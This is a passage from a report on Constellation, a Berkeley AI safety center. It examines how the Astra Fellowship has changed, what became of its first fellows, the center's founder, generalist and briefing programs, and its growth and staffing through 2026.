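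The next Astra round that Constellation advertised began almost two years later, in January 2026, and the program had changed a good deal by then. The round ran for three months, with a three-month extension, and the following round was due to run from September 2026 to February 2027.

| | Early 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 5 months |
| Pay | $15,000 for 10 weeks | $8,400 a month |
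| Housing | provided | not among the listed benefits |
| Computing budget | none listed | up to $15,000 a month for empirical fellows |
| Meetings with mentor | up to each advisor | weekly |
| Meetings with research manager | none listed | weekly |

Astra has thus adopted several features that set MATS apart in 2023. Constellation has also hired from MATS. Henry Sleight, an Astra fellow under Perez, built up the MATS program in London before joining Constellation's staff. Astra's pay has risen from $1,500 a week to about $1,940, but if fellows now pay their own rent in Berkeley, many are probably no better off.

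Fellows now join one of two streams. Those in the empirical stream run machine learning experiments on alignment, AI control, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them) and model evaluation. Earlier fellows published an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Applicants complete a coding test, work tests and an interview. The largest expense is the computing budget, which could reach $75,000 per fellow over five months, compared with a stipend of $42,000.

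The strategy and governance stream is for people who can work on loosely defined problems. Constellation created it after organizations in the office complained that even graduates of established safety programs often lacked strategic judgment and initiative. It looks for experienced safety professionals, promising junior candidates, and mid-career people from fields such as law, policy and national security. Most fellows work on a mentor's priorities. A few can study a subject of their own, such as how to stop AI from concentrating power, but Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* sets a high bar for this. Fellows in the stream also get $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences.

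Many of the mentors in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* work at Redwood or at Constellation's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Five of the 11 empirical mentors work at Redwood, including Shlegeris and Greenblatt. Three of the other six take part through fellowships run by their employers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors, 13 work at Coefficient Giving.

A fellow can learn a lot from a grantmaker about which problems nobody is working on. But the pressure to please funders that Omega described is likely to be stronger in a weekly meeting than at an occasional lunch. Constellation also encourages applicants to give a reference from within its own network where possible. Selectors can interpret such a reference more easily because they know the person writing it, but the preference favors applicants who already have friends in the field. Constellation does accept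 people with no experience in AI safety. UK-based fellows can work from a second site in London.

### What became of the first Astra fellows

As its main evidence for Astra, Constellation says that over 80% of the first cohort "are now working full-time in AI safety roles". It names Redwood, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the US and British governments' AI testing bodies among the employers. In a 2026 forum post inviting applications, bruce wrote that 80% "landed" full-time safety jobs after Astra. Someone who took such a job and later left it would count toward bruce's figure but not Constellation's.

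Both versions of the figure are based on a small number of fellows. Constellation planned for about 20 but gives no final headcount. If there were exactly 20, then 80% is 16 people and "over 80%" is at least 17. That is a good result for those fellows but a weak basis for predicting how later ones will do. By a standard statistical calculation, a program with a true long-run success rate anywhere from about 58% to 92% could plausibly see 16 successes in 20.

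It is harder to know how many of them would have found such jobs without Astra. The fellows won their places partly on their promise as safety researchers, and the field grew quickly over the next two years. Constellation offers no comparison group. The best one would be applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of them had also found safety jobs, Astra's contribution would look much smaller than 80%. Constellation's much lower figure for MLAB is not a suitable comparison, because that course was far shorter and the figure covered only jobs at top organizations.

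The figure is also higher because Constellation expects many fellows to join the organizations that mentor them, so for some fellows Astra works like a long job trial. Michael Chen worked with METR during the program and joined its policy team immediately afterward. Aryan Bhatt worked under Shlegeris and was hired by Redwood, where he now leads a team. He is also an Astra mentor. Both men credit Astra with their jobs, and the program probably did introduce them to their employers. METR and Redwood might still have found them through ordinary hiring, though perhaps later and with less confidence.

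The clearest case for Astra is *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop and one of the most widely read forecasts of its kind. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the advisors, through the program, and the three began writing the scenario there. Lifland and Dean later co-founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo now directs, and both are now Astra mentors too. Someone would have filled a job at METR without Astra, but this group might never have formed. A program with 20 fellows needs only one or two such results to justify its cost, though the next cohort may not produce one.

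### Founders, generalists and officials

Constellation has since added programs for people who want to start organizations. Its incubator originally offered four months of funding, operational support and contacts. The incubator's successor, the Founders Residency, lasts six months and provides no direct funding. Constellation planned to host three to six teams from January 11 to July 2, 2027, with up to four people from each working in the office. Each team gets a Constellation staff member who helps with decisions and introductions, and has a review around the fourth month. The residency has no curriculum, and Constellation takes no equity in projects that are businesses.

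Constellation reasons that founders at this stage usually have some money already and need good colleagues and candid criticism more. It offers to introduce those without funding to donors who make grants of $250,000 or more. This makes the program cheaper to run and lets the donors decide which projects deserve money. It also makes the residency less useful to founders no donor knows yet, who may need the most help.

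Constellation makes the case for founders to come to Berkeley by comparing the city's AI safety groups to Silicon Valley. Economic geographers have long observed that firms in the same trade benefit from being close together because they share workers, suppliers and unwritten knowledge. The argument fits the early history of ARC Evals. It is less clear that the benefit lasts, since Constellation expects most teams to leave after six months. People who eat together every day may also come to share the same mistaken assumptions, which would be a serious problem in a field that is trying to anticipate unfamiliar dangers.

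The Generator Residency, which began in summer 2026, brings individual generalists, people whose strength is more in organizing and building things than in research, to Berkeley for three months to work on projects that would serve the whole field. By early November it had produced two new programs, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. Both are too new to judge, but the residency produced them quickly.

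Constellation also tries to reach people who will never work in AI safety. Its Senior Briefings Program arranges visits by senior decision-makers who want to learn about AI risks from researchers. Ada Lin, who spent more than a decade in civil rights litigation, policy and advocacy, runs the program. The building suits this purpose because visitors can meet people from several organizations in one day. However, they will mostly hear from people who already think the risks are serious, and may mistake their agreement for a consensus among AI researchers generally.

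The Constellation team that manages Astra also supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, through which the two companies train outside researchers in AI safety. Peter Wallich, who helps lead the team, provides research management to both Anthropic and Astra fellows, according to MIT's *Peter Wallich*. For Astra fellows, this means regular meetings, office hours and online help from someone other than their mentor.

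Sharing these managers makes sense because the companies' own researchers have little time to supervise beginners. It also gives Constellation a working relationship with companies whose models some people in its office evaluate. An evaluator who shares a lunchroom with the companies' fellows, and may hope to hire them, has more reason to stay on good terms with the companies than one who works elsewhere, though there is no sign that this has softened anyone's findings.

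### The center in 2026

By late 2026 Constellation occupied seven floors and housed more than 25 organizations, a modest increase from the roughly 20 it had served in early 2023. The organizations worked on model evaluation, alignment, AI control, governance and policy.

The number of people seems to have grown much faster. The 2025 call for visiting fellows gave a figure of more than 100 people a week. An undated job advertisement, Constellation's *Director of Site Services*, gave more than 200, and the 2026 Astra advertisements gave 300. However, the Astra figure is sometimes for weekly "visitors" and sometimes for weekly "visits". Someone who comes in every weekday makes five visits, so the latest figure may not mean another 100 people.

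Running the building takes a large staff. The director of site services would lead a team of 11, most of them in the kitchen, and the organization expected the team to grow to between 16 and 19 within two years. Constellation Institute had 13 employees in 2023 and listed 33 staff in November 2026, apparently leaving out most of the cooks. Eight of the 33 worked on the research programs, which had barely existed when Constellation left Redwood.

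Redwood's researchers are now among the center's users. Bhatt calls the center "the single place in the world with the highest density of AI safety talent." Redwood, a small group, contributes mentors to the center's programs and has hired at least one former Astra fellow and one former visiting fellow.

Constellation had listed Nicole Ross as interim chief executive by February 2026, and she still had that title in November. Alexandra Bates was interim head of Ross's former team, so two of the four people listed as Constellation's leaders held temporary posts. During that time, Constellation opened the Generator Residency and began taking applications for the Founders Residency.
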